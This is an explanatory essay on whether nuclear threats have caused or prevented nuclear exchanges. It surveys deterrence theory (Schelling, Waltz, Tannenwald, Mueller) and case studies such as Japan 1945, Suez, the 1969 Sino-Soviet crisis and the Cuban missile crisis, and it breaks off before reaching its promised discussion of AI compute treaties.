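# Whether Nuclear Threats Have Ever Caused or Prevented a Nuclear Exchange, and What That Means for AI Compute Treaties

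## How a nuclear threat is supposed to prevent war, and how it could cause one

Nuclear weapons are bombs and warheads that get their explosive force from splitting or fusing atomic nuclei. The United States dropped two on the Japanese cities of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, when no other country had any. Eight more states have built them since. Nuclear-armed states have continued to fight wars, occasionally against each other on a small scale, and several have threatened to use their nuclear weapons. Because only one side used them in 1945 and nobody has detonated one in war since, there has never been a nuclear exchange, meaning nuclear strikes by at least two states on each other.

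No nuclear threat has led to a nuclear exchange, because there has never been one. Whether a threat has ever prevented an exchange is harder to establish, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the threat. A historian writing in a chapter published by the Cato Institute compares the problem with the First World War, whose causes scholars still dispute despite having millions of pages of documents. Explaining why a war didn't happen is harder still. The absence of an exchange also doesn't show that threats were safe, since a threat can make war more likely without war following. Judging their effect therefore depends largely on how a threat might restrain or provoke an opponent, and on what evidence either effect would leave.

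### The vocabulary of threats

Deterrence means threatening harm to keep an opponent from doing something. During the Cold War, the United States let the Soviet Union know that an invasion of Western Europe could bring a nuclear response, and then waited. Compellence means threatening harm to make an opponent do something new or stop something it has already begun, as when a government tells an invading army to go home or face attack. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) distinguishes the two by who has to make the next move. A driver who parks across the road deters an oncoming car, because the other driver must now choose whether to collide. To compel the parked car to move, the other driver has to arrange things so that he will be forced to collide unless it does, which is harder to do and harder to make believable.

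General deterrence discourages challenges before any crisis begins, as when a government never drafts a plan to invade its nuclear-armed neighbour. Immediate deterrence tries to stop a particular attack during a crisis, for instance by warning a state whose troops are massing. When general deterrence works, no crisis occurs and nobody records why, so historians mostly study cases in which it had already partly failed.

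Extended deterrence is a threat to retaliate on behalf of an ally, such as the American promise to its partners in NATO. It raises the question of credibility, which is how far the target believes the threatener would carry it out. *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Waltz, 1981) quotes the British opposition leader Hugh Gaitskell, who traced the wish for a British bomb to doubts about whether Americans would "risk the destruction of their cities on behalf of Europe". France built its own weapons because of similar doubts.

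The last term is second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. A country has it if, for example, it has a missile submarine that the attacker cannot find. Waltz, a political scientist, thought that perhaps ten real weapons and ten dummies would be enough, with rivals left to guess the number. To prevent retaliation, an attacker has to find and destroy every weapon, and in 1962 the US Tactical Air Command would not promise to destroy more than 90% of the Soviet missiles in Cuba.

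### How small a chance of retaliation is enough

Suppose a government is weighing an attack. If the victim does not retaliate, the attacker gains G. If the victim does, the attacker loses L. Call the chance of retaliation p. The attacker does better to hold back when

p × L > (1 − p) × G

that is, when the expected loss outweighs the expected gain. Rearranged, the attacker holds back once p exceeds G / (G + L). With G = 10 and L = 1,000 the threshold is 10/1,010, or about 1%. If the victim had only conventional forces and could inflict a loss of 20, the threshold would be a third.

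That gap is central to Waltz's case. "Uncertainty of response, not certainty, is required for deterrence," he wrote, because an attacker who guesses wrong may lose everything. He also thought nuclear weapons make miscalculation less dangerous. Before a conventional war, leaders on both sides can persuade themselves that a narrow advantage is enough to win. With nuclear weapons, even a large error in estimating L changes little. Halving L to 500 only raises the threshold from 1% to 2%.

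The weak points are in the inputs. L is the loss as the decision-maker feels it, which need not be the loss to the country. Wilson, in *Deterrence Theory*, a chapter from a book arguing for a future without nuclear weapons, points to wartime leaders who tolerated enormous civilian suffering on their own side, such as Stalin at Leningrad. If such a leader counts L as 50, the threshold rises from 1% to about 17%. Wilson's weaker argument is that no other kind of deterrence works every time, and that even the death penalty regularly fails to stop murderers. The comparison is loose because a murderer, unlike an invading state, can hope to go unidentified.

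The inequality also sets the value of doing nothing at zero. Jervis, in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), notes that a state can rationally start a war it expects to lose if the alternative looks worse. If holding back brings a loss of S, the threshold becomes (G + S) / (G + L). With S = 200, it jumps to 21%, so a cornered government is much harder to deter than a comfortable one. Waltz accepted this and drew the hopeful conclusion that other states will take great care never to make a nuclear power desperate. Only the history of crises can settle whether they do.

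### Why carry out the threat at all?

Everything so far treats p as given. But after an attack, retaliation will not bring back the destroyed cities, and it may draw more warheads. If the attacker has a second-strike capability, the threat to retaliate looks like a threat to commit suicide, and a ruthless government that reasoned this way might put p close to zero. The threat is even harder to believe when it is meant to protect an ally's territory.

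Waltz thought this was backwards. The attacker would have to stake its survival on the victim staying calm in the hour after a nuclear strike, and no government could be sure of that. He added that states usually value their own territory more than an attacker values taking part of it, so the defender is normally more determined.

Schelling had another answer, which he called the threat that leaves something to chance. The threatener does things that make all-out war somewhat more likely, without claiming that it would choose such a war, and "the final decision is not altogether under the threatener's control". The war could start through a false alarm, a panicking officer, a mechanical failure or a misreading of the other side's intentions. Schelling illustrates this with two people in a boat. If one threatens to tip them both into the water unless the other rows, the other will not believe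 him, but may well start rowing if he begins to rock the boat.

This changes what conventional forces are for. American troops in Europe looked too few to stop the Red Army, so they were usually described as a trip wire that would set off general war. Schelling replaced the single wire with a series of them, each attached to a chance mechanism, so that the daily probability of war rises as the invader advances. An American government could believably begin raising that risk without having decided to fight a general war. If it had misjudged the opponent, who turned out to be unable to stop, a threat carrying a one-in-twenty chance of general war would still leave a nineteen-in-twenty chance of avoiding it.

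The same device suits compellence, but the danger begins as soon as the threat does, so a small probability works better than a large one. Schelling imagined a black box with a roulette wheel inside that spins once a day and starts a total war on one result. It keeps spinning until the opponent gives in, and its owner cannot switch it off. A 1% risk each week accumulates to almost 10% after ten weeks and about 41% after a year, so this kind of pressure is bearable only if the opponent can comply quickly.

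The danger must be real for the threat to work. Schelling argued that a state that somehow removed every chance of accident would also remove part of its threat. He also wrote that a government that provokes a crisis and avoids war has little reason to think the next crisis will be less risky, just as someone who survives one round of Russian roulette has little reason to think the game is safe.

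### How a threat can bring on the war

One route runs through pre-emption, which means striking first because one believes that the opponent is about to strike. Let q be the chance that the opponent is about to attack, D the cost of taking the first blow and F the cost of striking first. A government that looks only at these costs strikes when

q × D > F

With D = 1,000 and F = 800, it has to be more than 80% sure that an attack is coming. With F = 300, the threshold is only 30%. F depends mostly on how much of the opponent's arsenal a surprise attack would destroy. Missiles in the open, or bombers parked on two airfields, lower F for whoever fires first. A nuclear threat backed by such vulnerable weapons can therefore provoke the attack it is meant to prevent, because the threat raises the opponent's estimate of q while the weapons' vulnerability lowers the opponent's F.

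This is why Waltz attached conditions to his optimism. Part of the force must look able to survive an attack, its survival must not depend on firing early in response to what may be a false alarm, and the weapons must be secure against accidental or unauthorised launch. He expected new nuclear states to meet these conditions without much trouble, since warheads are small and easy to hide. His long-standing opponent Scott Sagan, who studies how organisations fail, contends in their joint book, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, that new nuclear states lack adequate organisational controls over their weapons.

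Schelling built a small model to test whether mutual fear alone can produce a war that neither side wants. Two states each value peace at 1, surprising a waiting opponent at 0.5, a simultaneous attack at 0, and being surprised at -0.5. Each state also has some chance of attacking when it should not, through madness or malfunction, and both know these chances. Schelling expected the states' fears to reinforce each other, with each more inclined to attack because the other might, but they did not. Both states wait as long as both chances are below 50%, and both attack at once if either chance exceeds 50%. The fears reinforced each other only when he replaced the states' calculations with the assumption that each side's nervousness rises with the other's.

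His players know each other's chances of irrational attack exactly, which no real government does, so the exact threshold should not reassure anyone much. Another result of the model applies better to real governments. If surprise attacks achieved surprise only half the time, the limit would rise from 50% to 75%. A state can therefore have good reason to weaken its own first-strike capability, or even to pay to improve its rival's warning system.

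Defences against nuclear attack could also make one more likely. *Assessing the Uncertainty of Nuclear Deterrence* (Steward, 2017) recounts the dispute between Schelling and the strategist Herman Kahn, who wanted the United States ready to limit the damage of a nuclear war and win it. A finished shield might well discourage attack, but a half-built one gives a rival reason to think that its own deterrent will soon be worthless and that, if it is ever going to strike, it should do so now.

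War can also start without anyone deciding to start it. In a crisis a state may order a nuclear alert, which raises the readiness of its nuclear forces. The American scale, DEFCON, runs from 5 in peacetime to 1 at the highest readiness. An alert protects bombers and missiles against surprise attack and shows that the government is serious. It also strengthens the incentive to react before anyone has properly checked a warning, and it can look to the other side like preparation for an attack. Schelling thought it likely that "the probability of inadvertent war rises with crisis". He saw this risk both as a hazard and as what makes the kind of threat he described work, so the threat cannot work without the hazard.

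### Peace at the top, fighting below

In 1965 Glenn Snyder described what scholars now call the stability-instability paradox. If each of two nuclear powers is confident that neither will start an all-out nuclear war, each may feel freer to use force at lower levels. Jervis reports that some observers believed Moscow could send military aid and surrogate troops to Africa because the nuclear stalemate shielded it. He also points out that nuclear weapons did not stop the Soviet Union and China from skirmishing along their border, or Syria, which had no nuclear weapons, from nearly pushing Israel off the Golan Heights in 1973.

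The deterrence inequality shows how this can happen. If the prize shrinks to G = 1 and L stays at 1,000, the threshold falls to about one in a thousand. An aggressor who thinks the chance of nuclear retaliation for a border raid is lower than that will go ahead, and may then do it again. *Credible Commitments*, a University of California, San Diego text on threats, calls this salami tactics, in which each slice is too thin to set off the threatened response.

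Schelling's argument suggests the opposite. If a limited war can escalate into a general one, fear of the general war should deter limited wars too. So the paradox is strongest where leaders feel sure they can control escalation, and the threat that leaves something to chance works best where they don't. It also follows that "nuclear threats prevented an exchange" and "nuclear threats prevented war" are separate claims, and evidence for the first can count against the second.

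### Four explanations of the same record

Waltz attributed the peace after 1945 mainly to deterrence, and partly to there being only two great powers. He contrasted the caution of Kennedy and Khrushchev over Cuba with the Crimean War, which Britain and France blundered into with little information and hopes of an easy win. Deterrence requires leaders to dislike running catastrophic risks, but they do not have to be wise or even especially rational. They should also be more careful when more is at stake, and Waltz believed they had been. He cited Washington's assurance to Moscow in 1956 that it would not interfere in Hungary, and its long war in South-East Asia, which it could fight because neither great power had a vital interest there.

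Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, starts from cases that fear of nuclear retaliation doesn't explain. The United States did not use the bomb again in the decade or so after 1945, when it had first a monopoly and then an overwhelming lead. Nor did it use nuclear weapons in Vietnam or against Iraq in 1991. Britain did not use them in the Falklands, nor the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. None of the enemies in these wars could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Tannenwald attributes this restraint to a nuclear taboo, a moral and political norm against using nuclear weapons that is separate from fear of retaliation. The taboo did not exist in 1945, and 80% of Americans surveyed after the war approved of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. By November 1950, during the Korean War, a State Department official was warning that the bomb had "the status of a peculiar monster conceived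 by American cunning".

The same officials also had practical reasons not to use the bomb. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the stockpile too small to use in Asia, saw few useful targets in Korea, and worried that an indecisive strike would make the weapon less frightening elsewhere. Tannenwald separates the motives by reading what people said while they were deciding. If only material interests mattered, they should have discussed escalation, targets and supplies, whereas if a taboo was at work, somebody should have said that using the bomb was wrong or that the world would think so. She finds both, and claims only that the pattern of non-use makes no sense without the taboo, not that the taboo explains most of it. As she notes in a later article, a rationalist could still call the taboo a sensible convention about uniquely destructive weapons that nobody can defend against.

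Mueller's *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) argues that the major powers would have avoided a third world war even without nuclear weapons. The previous one had killed some 50 million people, and the only states able to start another were its two big winners, both fairly content with what they held. Soviet doctrine emphasized subversion and revolution over Hitler's kind of conquest, and everybody expected a war between the blocs to escalate. Stalin also had reason to fear American industry with or without the bomb, since during the Second World War it had sent the Soviet Union 409,526 trucks and half a pound of food a day for every Soviet soldier. Mueller compares nuclear and conventional world war to jumping from the fiftieth floor and the fifth: the first is more terrifying, but anyone moderately satisfied with life will do neither. He made the same case thirty years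 later in the Cato Institute's *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*.

Jervis answered that the difference between the two falls matters. Most people in the defeated countries survived the Second World War, many went on to prosper, and the Allies were better off for having fought. A nuclear war could ruin both sides within days or hours, before anyone had time to negotiate. Conventional war also lets leaders hope for a quick victory with limited losses, such as Germany won in 1940 and Israel in 1967. Jervis seems right, but his argument shows only that nuclear weapons add a reason for caution, and Mueller's claim was that there were already enough reasons. *The Nuclear Taboo*, the book that grew out of Tannenwald's article, raises a stronger objection, which is that Mueller is talking about major wars. Contentment among the great powers does not explain why nobody used nuclear weapons in the many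 smaller wars that did take place.

Fewer people openly argue that luck prevented nuclear war, though Tannenwald gives it some role and Sagan's work on organisations offers a mechanism. On this view, threats, norms and contentment were all less reliable than they look, and on several occasions war was avoided by chance. *Kenneth Waltz* (2009), a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, called the debate between Waltz and Sagan a completely unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time.

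The explanations part company over what else should be in the record besides the missing war.

| Explanation | What it predicts that the others do not | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence (Waltz) | Restraint follows the opponent's ability to retaliate. Leaders press harder against states that cannot answer, and name retaliation as their reason for stopping against those that can. | Equal restraint towards opponents with no means of nuclear reply |
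| Taboo (Tannenwald) | Leaders refuse nuclear use even where it would help them and nobody could answer in kind. They give moral reasons, or cite other people's, and the resistance hardens over the decades. | Deliberations that weigh only targets, stockpiles and escalation |
| Irrelevance (Mueller) | Major powers avoid war with each other whatever the nuclear balance, and would have done so without the bomb. | A leader who wanted a major war and gave it up because of the other side's nuclear weapons |
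| Luck | Close calls in which the outcome hung on an accident or on one person's choice, and could easily have gone the other way | Alarms and accidents that several independent safeguards caught with room to spare |

More than one row can be true at once, and deterrence and luck are the hardest to separate. If Schelling was right, a leader who backs down because events are slipping out of control has been deterred by a real chance of disaster, but was also lucky that the disaster did not happen first.

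## Nuclear threats made to force an opponent to act

Compellence, the use of threats to force an opponent to act, is easier to study than deterrence because one government demands something, the other complies or refuses, and officials on both sides leave records of their reasons. Researchers can use these cases to learn how often governments believe nuclear threats and how they respond, but not how many wars nuclear weapons have prevented.

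The best-known sceptics, Sechser and Fuhrmann, conclude in *Nuclear Coercion in Myth and Reality* (2017) that "nuclear blackmail does not work". In their January 2024 paper *Compelling with the Bomb?*, Downes and Glaser count ten nuclear threats made since 1945 to force an opponent to act, and judge that three plausibly worked. The abstract of a later version, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (*Security Studies*, 2026), keeps the argument but no longer gives a success rate.

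### Which episodes count

Downes and Glaser define a nuclear compellent threat as a nuclear-armed state's demand that an adversary change the status quo, backed by a threat to use a nuclear weapon if the adversary refuses. Either part can be implicit. A state can convey the threat by flying armed bombers, and after months of negotiation both sides may know the demand without anyone repeating it. Owning nuclear weapons during a dispute is not enough to meet the definition. Only six of the fifty compellent threats by nuclear-armed states in Sechser and Fuhrmann's statistical data meet it.

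The definition also excludes twenty well-known episodes. In eleven, the threat was meant to deter, as in the Berlin blockade of 1948, the Taiwan Strait crises of the 1950s and the threats between the United States and North Korea in 2017. In four others, a government made a demand but no nuclear threat, as Britain did over the Falklands in 1982. President Truman made a threat without a demand in November 1950, when he said the United States was considering using nuclear weapons in Korea but did not say what China had to do to avoid it. Downes and Glaser also leave out Israel in 1973 and Pakistan in 1990, because those governments aimed their nuclear signals at Washington, hoping to draw it into the crisis, and their enemies may not have noticed the signals.

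What remains is this list, with the results as Downes and Glaser judge them:

| Date | Threat | Demand | Nuclear signal | Route | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | US to Japan | Surrender unconditionally | Truman's warning after Hiroshima | Surprise | Plausible success |
| 1956 | USSR to Britain and France | Withdraw from the Suez Canal | Letters hinting at rocket attack | Surprise | They withdrew, for other reasons |
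| 1958 | USSR to US, Britain and France | Leave West Berlin | Some twenty nuclear tests, missiles in East Germany | Selection | Failure |
| 1961 | USSR to US, Britain and France | Leave West Berlin | About fifty nuclear tests | Selection | Failure |
| 1962 | US to USSR | Remove missiles from Cuba | Alert at DEFCON 2 | Both | Plausible success |
| June 1969 | USSR to China | Resume border talks | Practice bombing of mock nuclear sites | Selection | Failure |
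| August 1969 | USSR to China | Resume border talks | Enquiries abroad about a strike on China | Selection | Plausible success |
| October 1969 | US to USSR and North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | Secret worldwide alert | Selection | Failure |
| 1973 | US to Egypt | Drop a request for US and Soviet troops | Veiled warning to President Sadat | Surprise | Egypt complied, for other reasons |
| 2001–02 | India to Pakistan | Stop supporting terrorists and hand over twenty suspects | Missile movements and a missile test | Selection | Failure after brief concessions |

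The list could miss the most effective threats, because a weak state might give way before anyone threatens it, leaving no crisis to record. Downes and Glaser reply that nobody would expect a nuclear threat over a minor issue, so these early concessions would have to be large, and they know of none. A target would also do better to wait, since the threat might never come and the target could still give in if it did. Other scholars have offered four cases in which a state supposedly gained concessions just by acquiring the bomb. In three, the concessions came from allies. The fourth is US recognition of communist China, but Washington probably had other motives, including a wish to isolate the Soviet Union.

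There is also a bias in the other direction. Governments may avoid threatening opponents who look certain to refuse, so the 30% success rate that Downes and Glaser report may overstate how effective nuclear threats are in general. They accept this, but say it matters little to them because they want to explain when threats work, not how often.

### Two routes to a threat

Downes and Glaser think selection shapes most nuclear crises. A government that fears its opponent's nuclear weapons and doesn't care much about the dispute will stay out or give way early, so those that stay in tend to be evenly matched once their determination is added to their military strength. The size of each arsenal then no longer predicts the winner, because both sides took it into account before they got this far. Similarly, good starting cards are a weaker predictor of who will win late in a hand of poker, because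 most players with weak cards have already folded. The outcome of a crisis that gets this far depends on what the two sides learn about each other's determination during it.

A nuclear threat can work by surprise when the target doesn't know about the weapons or has dismissed them as irrelevant. Japan in 1945 is the clearest example. The threat forces the target to reconsider whether to give in, so a large nuclear advantage should help the country making it.

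If Cuba counts as a surprise, two of the four surprise threats plausibly succeeded, compared with one of the six made by selection. This fits the theory, but with only ten threats, so would many other results. For the selection route, the theory predicts only "a mix" of successes and failures, a prediction that is hard to disprove. Downes and Glaser say that only one case, the Sino-Soviet crisis of 1969, shows two states escalating against each other at length in the way they describe.

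### Japan and Suez: compliance with more than one cause

On 26 July 1945 the Allies issued the Potsdam Declaration, which told Japan to surrender unconditionally or face "prompt and utter destruction". It did not mention an atomic bomb, and Japanese leaders could reasonably have expected more firebombing. Downes and Glaser therefore date the nuclear threat to 6 August, when an atomic bomb killed at least 70,000 people in Hiroshima and Truman threatened "a rain of ruin from the air" if Japan held out. On 9 August the United States bombed Nagasaki, killing another 35,000, and the Soviet Union invaded Japanese-held Manchuria. Japan accepted the Allied terms on 15 August.

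Historians still disagree about whether the atomic bombs or the Soviet invasion did more to bring about Japan's surrender. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa gives more weight to the invasion and Richard Frank to the bombs. According to Hasegawa, most of the cabinet understood by 7 August that more atomic bombs might follow. Yet the cabinet stayed divided until Emperor Hirohito intervened, so belief in the threat was not enough by itself. Downes and Glaser conclude that the bombs played at least a significant role and that it may never be possible to separate the two causes. Japan's surrender is a poor guide to later crises because the United States had already carried out its threat once and Japan had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

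At Suez, the alternative explanation for the targets' compliance is much clearer. Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt in late October 1956, after President Nasser had nationalised the canal. On 5 November the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, wrote to London and Paris demanding that they stop, and asked how Britain would fare against stronger states with "rocket weapons". The attackers did stop, but the Soviet Union could not yet hit Britain or France with nuclear weapons, and historians with access to Soviet records confirm that Bulganin was bluffing. Prime Minister Anthony Eden and his colleagues do not seem to have worried much about the letter. Scholars almost unanimously credit American economic pressure instead. Sechser and Fuhrmann's data set still lists Suez as a success because it records only whether the target complied.

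### Korea 1953, a success that leaders remembered

The Korean War is the best-known case in which nuclear threats supposedly forced an opponent to act. President Eisenhower took office in January 1953, and the armistice followed in July. He and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, later said that nuclear threats had played a major part in getting China to agree to terms.

For that to be true, somebody must have delivered the threat. China certainly knew the American terms from the armistice talks, so the demand existed. But Downes and Glaser, drawing on earlier historical work, find that the evidence doesn't support any of the ways Washington supposedly communicated the threat. They exclude the case because it lacks a threat, so they don't have to decide why China signed. Counting it as a success would have raised their tally from three in ten to four in eleven.

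Truman, like Eisenhower and Dulles, recalled a threat that the records don't support. *Think Again* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2017) examines the story that he forced Soviet troops out of northern Iran in 1946 by telling the diplomat Andrei Gromyko, "We're going to drop it on you." Truman's memoirs imply that his blunt message worked, but he never issued the ultimatum. He and others either invented or misremembered it.

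Leaders have an obvious reason to claim that they made an enemy back down, but some accounts understate nuclear threats instead. In *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review of Sechser and Fuhrmann's book, Perkovich (2017) observes that early memoirs exaggerated the effect of nuclear weapons, while later ones tend to play down or omit nuclear threats because the nuclear taboo had grown stronger. Henry Kissinger, for example, left the October 1969 alert out of his memoirs. Without documents from the target's side, a leader's account of a nuclear threat is weak evidence in either direction.

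### Threats that targets disbelieved or failed to understand

In 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev demanded that American, British and French troops leave West Berlin, which lay inside communist East Germany. He renewed the demand in 1961, and the Western governments refused both times. He used tests and missile deployments as nuclear signals, but in words he threatened only to retaliate if the West used nuclear weapons first. He undercut his threats by offering concessions and by extending and finally cancelling his deadlines. He also never signed a separate treaty with East Germany, a step that would have meant daring the Americans to force their way into the city. American officials concluded that he was unlikely to act. Some have argued that he won because West Germany gave up the idea of having nuclear weapons, but Downes and Glaser find little support for this in the most authoritative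 histories.

India made a similar mistake after terrorists attacked its parliament in December 2001. It sent 800,000 troops to the Pakistani border, moved its nuclear-capable Prithvi missiles into northern Punjab and test-fired a longer-range Agni. The troops then waited at the border for months while Pakistan deployed its own. Indian officials also said that they would use nuclear weapons only in reply to Pakistani ones. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, made superficial concessions and soon reversed them. The crisis was more dangerous than its outcome suggests, because Pakistan had organised its arsenal for first use and an Indian invasion might have led Pakistan to use it.

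President Nixon's nuclear alert of October 1969 failed because its targets could not tell what it was about. Nixon had written privately to North Vietnam's leader, Ho Chi Minh, threatening "measures of great consequence and force" unless peace talks made progress by 1 November. When Ho rebuffed him, Nixon ordered the alert, hoping that worried Soviet leaders would press Hanoi to settle. From 13 to 30 October, the air force stopped combat training flights, readied more bombers and flew nuclear-armed B-52s in circles over the polar ice.

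Nixon wanted Soviet intelligence to notice the alert without the American public finding out, so it was too limited to look like more than a bluff. Nobody told Moscow what it had to do to end the alert. Nixon and Kissinger apparently never considered that Soviet leaders, then in a nuclear crisis with China, might think the United States was about to intervene in that crisis.

Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" assumes that the opponent notices the growing danger and knows how to stop it. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017), in *Brinkmanship Busts*, found that both assumptions failed repeatedly. In all nine failed threats they studied, the target doubted the threat to some degree, and some targets misread the signals or missed them entirely.

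### The Soviet threat that China believed

On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a small uninhabited island in the Ussuri River, and killed about thirty of them. According to *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson, 2010), Mao Zedong wanted to deter Soviet pressure on China after the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia. Soviet leaders took the ambush as aggression. A larger battle followed on 15 March, after which Mao told his forces to stop.

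Soviet nuclear superiority had not prevented the ambush, and at first it did not help Moscow end the crisis. Soviet leaders wanted China to resume border talks. Mao ignored their early proposals, the nuclear warnings in the Soviet press and the practice bombing runs in June. On 26 July he rejected another offer of high-level talks. He thought the border mattered little to Moscow and doubted that a few nuclear strikes could defeat a country as large as China.

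In August Soviet officials began asking foreign governments and communist parties how they would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter* (Preble and Ruiz, 2026) describes a lunch in Washington on 18 August at which Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working as a diplomat, asked a State Department analyst the same question. He said such a strike would remove the Chinese nuclear threat for decades. Kissinger noted that the "Soviets would not ask such questions lightly", though Secretary of State William Rogers put the odds of an attack below fifty-fifty.

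On 27 August Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, told reporters about the Soviet enquiries. The same day, the Chinese Communist Party put Premier Zhou Enlai in charge of evacuating people and industry from the big cities, and the next day it mobilised the border provinces. Gerson thinks Chinese leaders reasoned that a government would not discuss such a plan with outsiders unless it was serious, and that Washington would not have publicised the enquiries unless it also took them seriously.

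Zhou met the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, at Beijing airport on 11 September, but still insisted that Moscow recognise before talks that the existing border rested on "unequal treaties". A journalist with KGB ties then added to China's alarm by writing in a London newspaper that Soviet nuclear weapons were aimed at China's nuclear facilities. Other alarms were probably unintentional. For example, no Soviet officials met Kosygin's plane when he got home, and Chinese leaders suspected that the rest of the Soviet leadership disagreed with him. On 7 October China dropped its precondition and agreed to talks.

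Hyun-Binn Cho offered another explanation in 2021, arguing that Romanian diplomats had passed on word of Nixon's interest in better relations and that Chinese officials expected talks with Moscow to bring Washington closer. Downes and Glaser answer that Cho has no direct evidence from Mao or his inner circle, and that the Chinese notes of the key Romanian meeting don't mention Nixon's message. Cho also accepts that the August enquiries had an immediate effect on Beijing. Preble and Ruiz stress China's defiance, citing Zhou's warning, passed on by a Pakistani air marshal, that a war would "know no boundaries". But Kissinger heard this in early August, before Helms spoke to reporters, so it is better evidence of the June threat's failure than of how the later threat was received. The evacuation orders, which began the day Helms spoke, are stronger evidence, and they support Downes and Glaser.

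After agreeing to talk, the Chinese leaders came to suspect, with little reliable evidence, that the Soviet Union would use the negotiations as cover for a surprise nuclear attack. By mid-October Mao and the central leadership had left Beijing, and on 18 October China put its small nuclear force on full alert for the only time in its history. Gerson believes that this reaction went far beyond anything Moscow intended and greatly increased the risk of accidental or inadvertent nuclear escalation. Nixon's secret alert was then in its first week, so American and Chinese nuclear forces were on alert at the same time for largely unrelated reasons. The talks opened on 20 October.

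### Why the two teams disagree

Sechser and Fuhrmann study nineteen cases: nine failures and ten episodes that others have called successes. They define nuclear threats more broadly than Downes and Glaser do. In *Roadmap for Part III* (2017), the introduction to their case studies, alerts, deployments and weapons or missile tests can all count as nuclear threats, so the nineteen include Korea in 1950–53, the Taiwan Strait in 1954–55 and North Korea's threats of 2013. They conclude that none of the ten apparent successes gives "unequivocal evidence that nuclear coercion works".

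They give three reasons why such threats are hard to believe. Conventional forces can often achieve the same goal, and a nuclear strike cannot secure a terrorist's extradition or hold territory. Other countries would react fiercely to nuclear use for anything short of national survival. And the threatener can usually live without what it is demanding, since it already does. In Trager, Beardsley and colleagues' *Roundtable XI-15* (2020), a set of reviews of the book, Tannenwald argues that the expected outcry is the main reason. If she is right, nuclear threats fail partly because of the nuclear taboo, and would become more believable if the taboo weakened.

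The two teams agree on most of what happened in 1969. Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that Soviet signals created a credible threat of nuclear attack. But because China conceded nothing once the talks began, Sechser and Fuhrmann write that if the crisis was a success for nuclear coercion, "it is a feeble one". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023) notes that the two countries reached no conclusive settlement for more than a decade. Downes and Glaser reply that Soviet leaders had used the threat to get China to negotiate and stopped making it once China did, so a later refusal to move the border cannot count against the threat.

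Downes and Glaser's measure is better for judging whether a nuclear threat can change an opponent's behaviour, but Sechser and Fuhrmann's is more useful to a government deciding whether a threat is worth making. The choice matters because there are so few cases. Treating 1969 as a failure cuts the success rate from 30% to 20%. Leaving out Nixon's alert and the 1973 note to Sadat, which were so vague that they barely qualify as threats, raises it from 30% to 38%.

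The two sides disagree less in practice than their slogans suggest. Dan Reiter, another reviewer in the roundtable by Trager and colleagues, compares nuclear coercion to a fire axe behind glass, which is useful only in dire circumstances. In their reply, Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that it could work if a state had weak conventional forces, if a crisis threatened its survival, or if states were no longer punished for using nuclear weapons. Their example is a Pakistani threat to strike New Delhi if Indian troops were marching on Islamabad.

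### No target answered with a nuclear strike

None of the ten threats led its target to use nuclear weapons. At least one target had nuclear weapons in every case except the threats against Japan and Egypt. After 1945, no country carried out its threat, even when the target refused.

Fear of nuclear retaliation explains only part of this restraint. Soviet leaders in 1969 believed a first strike could destroy China's small arsenal. They worried more about being drawn into an endless conventional war against a much larger population. Zhou played on this fear by telling Kosygin that China would treat a strike on its nuclear sites as war and "fight to the end". Gerson sees this as a rare case of conventional forces helping to deter a nuclear attack. China's agreement to talk also removed much of the reason for an attack, if Soviet leaders ever seriously meant to launch one.

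Eight threats against nuclear-armed targets are too few to show that such threats are safe. If each had independently carried a 10% risk of a nuclear exchange, there would still have been a 43% chance that none of the eight led to one.

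## Crises in which nuclear-armed opponents held back

The clearest evidence that nuclear weapons prevent war would be a case in which a leader wanted to attack a nuclear-armed opponent, had the forces ready, and held back for fear of nuclear retaliation. Such cases are hard to find. In *Nuclear Deterrence*, Wieninger (2004) examined 17 crises between nuclear powers and found only one, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which the two governments clearly avoided war because both had nuclear weapons.

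That is a strict test, because it requires evidence of both governments' motives even though fear on one side may be enough to prevent a war. It also does not show whether nuclear threats created the danger that the leaders then backed away from, as some scholars believe happened in the Cuban missile crisis.

### Why Khrushchev sent the missiles

In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba, whose leader, Fidel Castro, had defeated an American-backed invasion the year before. *Deterrence and the Cold War* (Lebow and Stein, 1995) traces the decision to moves that each side considered defensive. In the late 1950s Khrushchev made nuclear threats and boasted of a nuclear lead that he did not have. Kennedy responded in the spring of 1961 by speeding up the American build-up. His administration also deployed Jupiter nuclear missiles in Turkey and announced that the United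 States was ahead, hoping to discourage another Soviet challenge over Berlin. Khrushchev expected a second invasion of Cuba and sent the missiles to protect the island and offset the American advantage.

Kennedy then warned publicly that he would not tolerate Soviet missiles in Cuba. He thought Khrushchev had no such plan, and he wanted to deflect domestic pressure for an invasion. But Khrushchev had already decided to send the missiles, and he went ahead. After the United States discovered them, the warning made it much harder for Kennedy to leave them there.

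Lebow and Stein relied partly on interviews with Soviet officials, who had reason to describe the deployment as defensive. The historian Radchenko (2025), in *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, is more critical of Khrushchev, describing him as comfortable with nuclear blackmail and gambling for strategic gain. On either view, American nuclear superiority did not deter him from deploying the missiles. The CIA estimated that the Soviet Union could attack the United States with at most 350 nuclear weapons, against an American strike force of 3,500. Still, this was not a clear failure of deterrence. Downes and Glaser point out that Khrushchev expected to have the missiles working before Washington noticed them, so he did not think he was choosing a nuclear crisis.

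### The air strike that Kennedy put off

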